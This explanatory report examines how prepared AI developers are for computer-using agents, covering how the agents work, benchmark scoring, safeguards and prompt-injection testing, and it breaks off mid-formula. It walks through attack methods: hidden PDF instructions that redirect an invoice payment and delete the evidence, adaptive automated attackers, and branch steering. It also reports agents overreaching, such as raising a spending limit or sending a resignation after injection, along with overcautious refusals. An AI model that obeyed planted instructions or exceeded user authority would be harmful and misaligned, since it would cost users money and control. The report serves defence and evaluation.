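# Readiness of frontier AI developers to manage risks from computer-using agents

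## What computer-using agents are and what being ready for them means

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard to complete a task. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model opens programs, reads the screen, clicks and types until it judges the task finished. The best-known developers are Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Meta (the Muse agent).

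A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but a person still has to act on the answer. An agent can send an email, delete a folder or move money by itself, and some of those actions can't be undone. Several of the agents' weaknesses follow directly from how they work, so judging whether developers have prepared for this takes some knowledge of the technology.

### How an agent operates a computer

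Computer-using agents work in a loop, which Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a commentary from a startup that builds such agents, breaks into five steps. The software around the model captures a screenshot and a text description of what is on the screen. The model reasons over both, then outputs a command, such as a click on the "submit" button. The software executes the command, and a new screenshot showing any changes starts the next round. The agent has few commands to choose from. In OSWorld, a widely used test of these agents, they are mouse movements, clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and window operations, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

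OpenAI trained its first computer-using agent in two stages, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). (A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.) Supervised learning on worked examples taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, then taught it to reason, correct errors and cope with surprises.

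Programs have long been able to operate other programs through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that a program's maker offers for other software to call. A bank's API might accept only an account number, an amount and a currency. Developers have to write a separate integration for each program, and many programs have no API. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI designed its GPT-6 Astra model to navigate software much as a person does, so that developers need not build an integration for every application. In principle, such an agent can use any program a person can, including a twenty-year-old accounting package that nobody will write an integration for.

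The same generality makes an agent hard to restrict. A developer who connects a model to an API chooses which commands to expose, and can let it read invoices without letting it pay them. An agent that works through a screen can do anything the logged-in user is allowed to do. The user's notes, an advertisement and a stranger's email can also all appear in the same screenshot, and nothing in the image marks which of them carries the user's authority.

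In practice, "computer use" in late 2026 means a mixture of clicking and code. Steelman Labs studied how models solved OSWorld's newer, longer tasks and found that many of them bypassed the interface. Asked to book a hotel suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address to which the site sends its bookings, and sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in the same way. Steelman Labs sells an alternative and has an interest in calling this a flaw, but the behaviour still matters for safety because a "please check your order" page protects nobody if the agent never loads it. Some developers also deliberately give agents a way around the interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can use both screen actions and typed system commands on the same machine.

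### From a 2024 beta to agents that keep working

Anthropic was first to offer a computer-using agent, through a beta programme in 2024, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for a limited group of users. Operator worked in a web browser and did errands such as ordering groceries or booking a table. OpenAI trained the model to refuse banking transactions, and on sensitive sites such as email the agent paused whenever the user looked at another page.

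OpenAI's Operator ran on a specialised model. By March 2026 OpenAI had built computer use into a general model, GPT-5.4, which could issue keyboard and mouse commands in response to screenshots, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying subscribers.

This autumn's products go a step further: they are persistent agents, which keep working in the background on standing goals and have their own cloud computers and accounts. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September to compete with Meta's Muse, and a dot acts for its user through a separate machine in the cloud, according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example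 of a user telling a dot to watch the household internet bill. The dot may flag a price rise and look for a better deal after the user has closed the app. Keverenge also reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses and is working on having them help in live meetings.

Access to OpenAI's Dots has widened quickly. In September, personal users needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that Plus users must be 18 or over, that the Free and Go plans do not include a dot, and that users can pause theirs at any time. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager and, in the United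 States, can complete purchases if the user approves.

Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Muse, like Dot, can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events. Capelouto called Muse popular when Dots launched, but Forlini had written earlier that month that computer use by agents was not a mainstream part of working on a computer for most people.

Anthropic sells computer control through products such as Claude Cowork, which operates desktop applications and manages files. Its newest general model, Claude Fable 5.2, has been available to all users since 9 November and costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google has built software that lets Gemini operate a desktop and publishes test scores for the combination.

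### How much the agents can do

Agents score close to the maximum on short tasks. OSWorld's original tasks take a person about two minutes each, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the checked version and the leading agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Published results for longer tasks are easy to misread. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, while Steelman Labs reported in July that the best result on the same test was 20.6%. Both figures are correct, and most of the difference comes from how the results were scored.

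XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, set out its design in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 office and everyday workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, needed 318 commands per task on average. Emails and chat messages can arrive midway and change what the right answer is, and a simulated user answers questions if the agent thinks to ask. At the end, the test compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two formulas for turning checkpoints into a score. If task *i* earns a share *s*ᵢ of its credit, between 0 and 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

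- partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Suppose an agent has to pay a bill, and the task is scored on 25 equal checkpoints. The agent finds the right email, reads the right amount and fills in every field of the form, but sends the money to the wrong account. Its partial score is 96% and its binary score is zero, and only the binary score seems to matter for a payment.

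Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, while the 20.6% that XLANG Lab measured for Claude Opus 4.8 is a binary score. The same Opus run earned 54.8% in partial credit, so about 34 of the 52 points between the two headline scores reflect the different scoring methods. The rest reflects a better model and somewhat different conditions. In a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI specifies the subset of tasks that work without internet access, which is 82 of the 108. OpenAI published no binary score for Astra in that post.

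Newer results exist. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev listed these in late November 2026:

| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab, official settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
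| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, offline tasks, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The rows are not directly comparable because the task sets, graders and settings differ. They do show that the two scores can rank systems differently, since Simular's agent beats Meta's on partial credit but loses to it on finished tasks. This autumn's best agents seem to finish about a third of long office tasks without errors, perhaps four in ten. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the table omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released Astra in November and claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was better at computer use. A second test, Agents'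 Last Exam, has more than 1,000 tasks contributed by experts, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The best result on that test was 26.2% in Steelman Labs' July commentary and 59.3% in OpenAI's September launch post, but the two figures may not be comparable because researchers also score this test by either partial credit or finished tasks.

The gap between partial and full credit also helps show where agents fail. Claude Fable 5.1 hit 77.9% of checkpoints and completed 41.7% of tasks perfectly. If it had missed checkpoints at random, it would have completed roughly one task in a thousand perfectly. The misses must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which is mildly encouraging, since a developer could in principle learn which jobs to trust an agent with. XLANG Lab found that they were concentrated in tasks that depend on hidden facts the agent has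 to recover and keep track of. The agents it tested clicked and coded well enough, but they dropped constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors.

Those models date from last spring. OpenAI says Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on consequential decisions. It is also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for its predecessor. The added speed is useful, but it gives the user less time to notice a mistake.

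### Three sources of harm, and one invoice

A bookkeeper at a small firm might tell an agent to pay the printing company's invoice that came in this week. The agent opens the inbox, finds the email, opens the attached PDF, reads the amount and account number, signs in to the bank, fills in the transfer form and submits it. This is an ordinary task. One of XLANG Lab's workflows, a reimbursement claim, already requires an agent to pick the correct amount out of messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, react to a new email and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

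In the Operator system card, OpenAI grouped risks by whether they come from the user, the model or the website. The same grouping works for the invoice case.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, so that the agent acts for the attacker. For example, an attacker might email the firm a PDF with instructions in tiny pale type for any AI system that handles the document to send the payment to a different account and then delete the message. The bookkeeper wouldn't see the instructions, but the agent would read them and, if it treated them as part of its orders, send the money to that account. Ordinary invoice fraud, in which a forged letterhead fools a human clerk, may also fool an agent, but in prompt injection the attacker addresses the software directly and doesn't have to persuade a person.

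An unauthorised action is something the agent does that its user neither asked for nor permitted, with no attacker involved. The agent might find two invoices from the printer and pay both, or misread a digit. It might also hit a spending limit at the bank and raise the limit in the settings to complete the payment. The first two are blunders and the third is overreach. Developers do not always count them together, but the bookkeeper authorised none of them. In an early measure of blunders, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Operator also tended to copy long strings by reading them off the screen, and got them wrong, which is a problem for tasks that involve account numbers.

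Misuse occurs when the user deliberately directs the agent to do harm. For example, the bookkeeper might tell the agent to write convincing invoices for work nobody did and email them to four hundred companies. The agent would read an inbox, fill in forms and send messages, just as it does in honest bookkeeping, so a developer cannot remove the abilities used for fraud without also preventing the honest work.

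This classification is useful because a safeguard may work against one kind of harm and not another. Asking the user to approve the transfer can catch a misread digit, and can catch an account number injected by an attacker if the user checks it. It does nothing about misuse, because the user giving approval is the wrongdoer. Training a model to refuse criminal requests can help against misuse, but not against misreadings or injected instructions. It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of harm occurred. A payment to a strange account may look the same in the records whether an attacker or a misreading caused it, so counts of incidents by cause are uncertain too.

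Persistent agents make all three matter more. An instruction like "pay this invoice" becomes "pay the bills as they come in", and the bookkeeper may be asleep when the next bill arrives. An attacker no longer has to time an attack for when someone is using an agent. Once dots have their own email addresses, anyone who learns a dot's address may be able to email it directly.

### Five tests of readiness

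The five tests below are this reference's own, not taken from a law or an industry standard, and a reader who weighs them differently may reach a different verdict. They apply to each use of an agent separately, so the same agent can pass when it drafts forms for someone who checks each one but fail when it works unsupervised with an inbox and a bank login.

1. The developer measures the risk on the product it ships. A model in a laboratory and the same model inside a product have different instructions, tools and protections. OpenAI notes that its published GPT scores come from its research environment or its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. Operator's 13 errors in 100 describe the model before OpenAI added safeguards. That is useful for knowing what the safeguards have to catch, but the bookkeeper needs the figure for the finished product, with real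 email and a real payment step attached.

2. Safeguards bring the risk below a tolerance that the developer has stated. For prompt injection the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wants. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each try succeeds 1% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The right tolerance also depends on the damage. OpenAI graded Operator's tasks by severity and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome, which is a sensible start, though a grade is not yet a limit.

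3. Someone, or some system, detects failures and stops them quickly. "Quickly" has to mean before the harm is final, which for the invoice means before the bank releases the money. An agent that works while its user is away cannot lean on the user for this.

4. Outsiders can check. They need access to the product as customers get it, and enough detail about the developer's own tests to repeat them. Even for plain capability this is uncommon. Steel.dev remarks that independent reproductions of OSWorld 2.0 results, without the benchmark's authors, are still rare, and capability is the part that developers are keenest to advertise.

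5. A bad result can hold back a release. A developer can test carefully, publish everything and ship regardless, so there has to be some finding that would delay or stop the product. OpenAI had a rule of this kind when it released Operator: it could deploy only models that rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. The ratings covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. An agent that regularly paid the wrong account could have passed all four.

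## How the safeguards work and where their design limits them

Up to eight kinds of safeguard can apply between the bookkeeper's request and the money leaving the bank. Developers train the model to refuse criminal requests and to ignore planted instructions. Classifiers scan what the agent reads, and other software restricts which sites and apps it can use. A confirmation policy, the written rules for when an agent must stop and ask its user for approval, can require the agent to check with the bookkeeper before the transfer. An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks the agent's proposed actions, can block the transfer. A sandbox, an isolated computer or account, limits what the agent can reach, and monitoring checks the records for problems.

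Developers combine these safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Many of these failures happen because models cannot reliably tell instructions from information, and because agents can usually do more than their tasks require.

### Instructions and data arrive through one channel

A language model receives the developer's rules, the bookkeeper's request and the text of the PDF as one sequence of tokens, and it works out its next command from the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train the model to rank the user's words above a document's, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces that ranking, so text in the PDF can still change what the agent does.

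Database software once had a similar flaw. Attackers typed commands into the "name" field of a web form, and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model interprets a text and decides how to act on it in a single process. The agent's job also requires it to follow some instructions that a stranger wrote in the PDF, such as "Please pay £1,840 to the account below".

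Screens make the problem harder because the user's own notes and a stranger's email can appear in the same screenshot. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such environments "mixed-trust by default". An email that arrives through an API has separate fields for the sender and the body, whereas a screenshot is a grid of pixels in which text may appear anywhere. Attacks can also work without text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) altered the pixels of an advertising banner to steer a vision model's choice of where to click.

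OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, that prompt injection, like online scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company added that the nature of the attack makes it difficult to offer guarantees that hold every time. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside a warning from Brave, a browser company, that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable.

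Developers have since reported progress but have not claimed to have solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra the company's most robust model to date, though some attacks still succeeded when testers had 15 tries. In an appendix on Dots, added on 29 September, OpenAI said it was still addressing known vulnerabilities. It judged the launch appropriate because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), lists prompt injection among the problems that developers still need to work on.

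### An agent inherits its user's permissions

An agent that works through a screen can do whatever its logged-in user can, so in the bookkeeper's banking session it could also add a payee or download three years of statements. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program can use every permission available to it, whether or not the task requires it. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists what is within reach on an ordinary desktop, including browser cookies that keep the user signed in, access keys, personal files and a company's internal services.

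That paper, from May 2026, also measured the surplus. The researchers ran an agent on OSWorld tasks and recorded its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data over the network. The machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks needed roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files, and people doing the same tasks also used only a small subset.

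Developers could therefore remove many of an agent's permissions without stopping it from doing its work. That may not make paying the invoice much safer, because a payment to the wrong account uses the same system calls as a payment to the right one. The permissions set by the bank matter most for the invoice.

### Training the model to refuse and to resist

Refusal training addresses misuse by the user, such as a dishonest bookkeeper who wants fake invoices sent to four hundred companies. The developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This works when the purpose is clear from the request, but less well when the user splits the task up, asking for an invoice template on Monday, a list of companies on Tuesday and a mailing on Wednesday. OpenAI describes the same tactic in its threat model for cyberattacks, where a user combines individually permissible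 steps across sessions, accounts and products.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests from honest users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Operator avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time on a standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, its underlying model. Operator's refusal to make bank transfers would have protected the firm from a misdirected payment, but it would also have left the printer unpaid.

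Adversarial training targets the planted instructions in the PDF. OpenAI built a model solely to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the next version of the agent on the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

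Anthropic similarly hides injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed, while Anthropic says human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Developers can train only against attacks that someone has found, or ones that resemble them, so training reduces the risk to users but doesn't eliminate it. Of the safeguards, it burdens users least, because it adds no questions or delay.

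### Filtering what comes in and limiting where the agent goes

Classifiers on incoming content are separate models that check what the agent reads for prompt injections before it acts. Anthropic's classifiers look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, still receives suspicious content, but with a warning to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. The agent can still go wrong after the warning.

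A classifier has a fair chance of catching text in tiny, pale type addressed to "any AI system handling this document". It has much less evidence to work with if the attacker forges an invoice and prints a different account number in the usual place, because the document then contains no suspicious instruction. Making a classifier more sensitive can also disrupt legitimate work. Foerster and colleagues asked models to flag fake cookie banners and found that narrow instructions missed attacks, while broad ones interfered with harmless tasks.

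Limits on sites and apps don't depend on recognising an attack. Microsoft (2025) says that the agent in its Edge browser works from a curated list of sites and can't click past the warning page for a known scam, and that users can choose a strict mode in which they approve every site. OpenAI advises people to run its browser agent logged out whenever the task doesn't need an account. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta lets Muse users grant permission to read without permission to write, and limit that permission to one service, task, transaction or period.

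A bookkeeper who let the agent read email but not delete it would prevent the attack from hiding the evidence that way. The payment is harder to protect with such restrictions. The agent needs both the inbox, where the attack arrives, and the bank site, where the money leaves, to do the job, so a list of permitted sites can't exclude either. Every restriction also takes time to set up and limits what the agent can do.

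### Asking the user

OpenAI gives its agents the confirmation policy as written instructions and trains the model to follow them. The agent must get approval before actions such as sending certain communications or making purchases. In tests, OpenAI found fewer unintended outcomes with the policy than without it. The user also needs a trustworthy source to check the details against, because an attacker's account number would match the one in a forged PDF.

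It is hard to decide when an agent should ask the user before acting. Microsoft's Fara-1.5, a family of small browser agents, follows unusually explicit rules, which Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out in *Fara-1.5*. The agent checks whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal information, and it asks for whatever is missing. "Please book me a flight" does not count as authority to buy, so the agent fills in the form and asks before submitting it. If the user adds "you have my permission to submit the purchase", it submits without asking again. By the same logic, a bookkeeper who writes "pay the printer's invoice, you can submit it" may have waived the confirmation step before anyone has opened the invoice.

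Another weakness of a policy written in the model's instructions is that the model reading the PDF also decides whether to request approval. An injection that makes the model treat approval as already given may stop it from making the request. Meta separates the two jobs by having Muse propose an action and a system called Sentinel decide whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user.

### Approval fatigue

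Human approval also depends on people reading the requests they approve. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users before running commands. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone is little evidence that users aren't reading. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

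The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People also got worse over the course of a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The reviewer missed only six of the commands that testers caught, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 and still let 110 through.

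Many users turn off permission checks before repeated requests can wear them down. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

These numbers may not apply directly to payments. Anthropic published them to justify a product change that also lets its agents run longer without interruption. The testers were not risking their own files. And a dangerous line among dozens of technical commands is probably harder to notice than a box reading "Pay £1,840 to a new account?" Anthropic's data suggest that the kind of question matters. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual commands.

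Human approval therefore still makes sense for steps that are rare, consequential and easy to understand, but mostly not for routine ones. One approval per payment, showing the payee's name and whether the firm has paid that account before, seems worth the interruption. Meta's executives made a similar argument to Axios, saying that asking about every small action leads people to approve by reflex. Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. But even a single sensible question delays a persistent agent if it finds a bill overnight and nobody is awake to answer.

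### A second model as reviewer

Automatic review avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter either allows or flags each risky action, and leans towards flagging. The reviewer reasons through the case at length only if the filter flags the action, and this second stage clears most false alarms. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

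The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer, and removes files and web pages so that text planted in them can't reach the reviewer. This is a good defence against an agent that emails the firm's bank statements to a stranger, because the reviewer can see that nothing in the bookkeeper's request called for it.

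The reviewer is a poor defence against a wrong account number. If a bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the printer and the agent proposes to pay an account, the reviewer can't look at the PDF to see whose account it is. Anthropic accepts, as a drawback of the design, that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented an item the user never named.

An agent's clicks on a screen are also harder to review than typed commands, which can often be understood on their own. Foerster and colleagues note that a click at a given position might log in, delete data or open a malicious site. A reviewer has to see the screen to tell which, and this exposes the reviewer to the attacker's text again.

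In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. OpenAI reports that its equivalent, Auto-review, is also somewhat weaker when authorisation is ambiguous. Anthropic's reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, and the checks use a little extra computing.

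Some harm builds up from steps that each look innocent. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety classifiers could tell from the complete record of an agent's work if the work as a whole was safe. When GPT-5.5 ran the agent, off-the-shelf classifiers were right 38.8% of the time on average, while versions the researchers had trained on complete records averaged 82.4%. GPT-5.4, a general model without that training, was right 74% of the time. Developers who use their own large models as reviewers therefore probably start from a better position than the 38.8% figure suggests.

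### The sandbox and the monitors

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to the user's computer. OpenAI gives each dot its own cloud computer and browser, and Meta runs Muse on a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek. If the agent deletes a folder or opens an infected attachment there, the user's own PC is unharmed. But the sandbox doesn't protect the user's bank account. Once the agent has signed in, a wrong transfer from a cloud computer is as final as one from the user's own PC. The agent could also leak any user data held in the sandbox if it can send messages.

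Huang and colleagues describe the drawbacks of three places to run an agent. A cloud machine requires moving data to a provider, a separate PC is expensive and cut off from the user's work, and running the agent on the everyday PC exposes everything on it. Their own system quickly copies the live desktop, lets the agent work in the copy, and then either merges the result or discards it. This works well for overwritten files, but discarding the copy can't undo a sent email or a payment, so the system also needs rules that block such actions until someone approves them.

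OpenAI applies what it calls misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use in its released products, and has extended it to dots. The monitor inspects the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour, so it would probably not intervene over a small error such as a transposed digit on an invoice.

Review after the fact is aimed more at misuse and new kinds of attack. With Operator, OpenAI planned to use automated and human checks to detect abuse and then act against the accounts responsible, and it uses attacks found in real use to train the model. The dishonest bookkeeper might lose access after the first batch of fake invoices, but the honest one's money is already gone, so what OpenAI learns from that attack mostly protects later customers. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because it means inspecting what an agent does with its user's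 affairs.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Most of these layers depend on a model judging correctly. Ordinary software can instead enforce a limit that holds even when the model is wrong. In the invoice example, the simplest version needs no AI research. If the bank let the agent's login pay only accounts the firm had paid before, it would reject a payment to the attacker's account. Someone would have to approve each new supplier by hand, and fraudsters would then target that person.

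Foerster and colleagues tried a more general approach, adapting a design called CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. The design splits the agent into a planner model and a vision model. The planner receives the bookkeeper's request but never sees the screen. Before the agent takes any action, the planner writes a complete program for the task, with branches for situations that might arise, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears or signing in if the bank requires it. The vision model looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as where the "submit" button is. Ordinary software runs the program and uses that information to choose branches. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

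The design guarantees what the researchers call control flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps the planner wrote, under the conditions the planner set. If the program has no step for deleting email, hidden text cannot add one, no matter how many times an attacker tries.

The guarantee covers the program's steps but not the values that pass through them. A program for paying an invoice has to include a step that reads the account number, and the vision model can still read the attacker's number instead. The researchers also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, in which they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program closed the banner, and the click led to the attacker's site. The cross-checks they added stopped some versions of their attacks but missed others.

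The design also can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, the system can't turn "Do whatever the client asks for in this email" into a program before anyone has opened the email. Vague requests also increase the number of branches the program must cover. On OSWorld, the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, it kept 28%, which is more relevant to payments because an agent shouldn't attempt the same payment five times. The tests used models from 2025, and results depended mainly on the quality of the planner, so today's models would probably do better.

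### What the developers ship by default

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to resist prompt injections. The companies differ more in who decides whether to take a risky action and where the agent runs.

| | OpenAI (Dots) | Anthropic (Claude apps) | Meta (Muse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a risky action | The agent, following a confirmation policy, and Auto-review for certain commands | An automatic reviewer, on most apps and the Pro, Max and Team plans | Sentinel, which allows, blocks or refers it |
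| When the user has to approve | Before certain messages and purchases | In Claude Code, after repeated blocks | Before more sensitive actions |
| Where the agent runs | Its own cloud computer | In Cowork, the user's own desktop and browser | A dedicated virtual machine |

Anthropic has moved furthest from relying on human approval. In October it announced that the automatic reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and for Enterprise customers after it notified their administrators. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

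Anthropic's safeguards for screen control are less clear. As of June, the company was warning Cowork users that Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", and urging caution on sites that handle money. In the October announcement, it did not say whether the reviewer now covers clicks.

As described, Meta's design seems the most separated, with one system proposing actions and another, Sentinel, deciding whether to allow them. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) presented the design on launch day as a way for users to judge how far to trust the agent. Testing is needed to establish how well Sentinel makes these decisions.

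This report counts Google's layers as unknown rather than absent. Google hosts the published code for CaMeL and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose brief recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions and monitoring for companies that deploy agents, but neither fact establishes what a Gemini customer gets by default.

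## Developers' own tests of prompt injection

Anthropic has published attack success rates ranging from 0% to 91% for a single model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports the 0% rate for attacks on a browser agent with the company's strongest safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released less than six weeks apart from the first, reports the 91% rate for Opus 5 as a programming agent without those safeguards, facing a more powerful attacker. Both figures are correct, but the tests differed in the attacker, the number of tries and the safeguards.

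### How a test produces a rate

Each test scenario pairs an ordinary task with a harm an attacker wants to cause. In the bookkeeper's case, the task would be paying the printer's invoice and the harm would be a transfer to the attacker's account. Testers plant an instruction in a page, email or file that the agent will read, run the agent in a sandbox and check whether the harm occurred. For its browser test, Anthropic keeps only scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, so the rate describes what happens after an agent encounters an attack, not how often agents encounter one.

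Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. But a model can do well against known attacks and fail against new ones, as Anthropic warns. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises the attack based on how the agent responds. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic used one that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Its main tool is now Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the programming tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest. Shade benefits from training on the scenarios in advance, but the test is easier for the newest model than it would be if Shade had trained against that model too.

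The strength of the attacker can matter more than the choice of model. When Gray Swan ran its older version of Shade against Opus 5 as a programming agent, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. It then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic describes the new attacker as a stress test, not a representation of expected real-world threats, partly because it practises on the scenarios in the test. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the 2.68% figure more reliable, because the older attacker also practised on the test scenarios.

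OpenAI found a similar spread when it compared human testers with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Against GPT-5.1, the human testers found a working attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red found one in 84%. The human result alone would have made the model seem fairly safe.

Testers also count successes either per attempt, which shows how often a single attack works, or per scenario, which shows how often an attacker who keeps trying gets through. The two rates can differ widely. Anthropic's browser test makes ten attempts at each scenario. Without safeguards, 31.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%.

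Finally, testers can switch the safeguards around the model on or off. Anthropic usually reports results for both settings. Testing with the safeguards off helps in comparing models and shows what would happen if the safeguards failed, but some products never run without them. Claude Cowork, for instance, always runs the classifiers that check incoming content.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

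If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

- *P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

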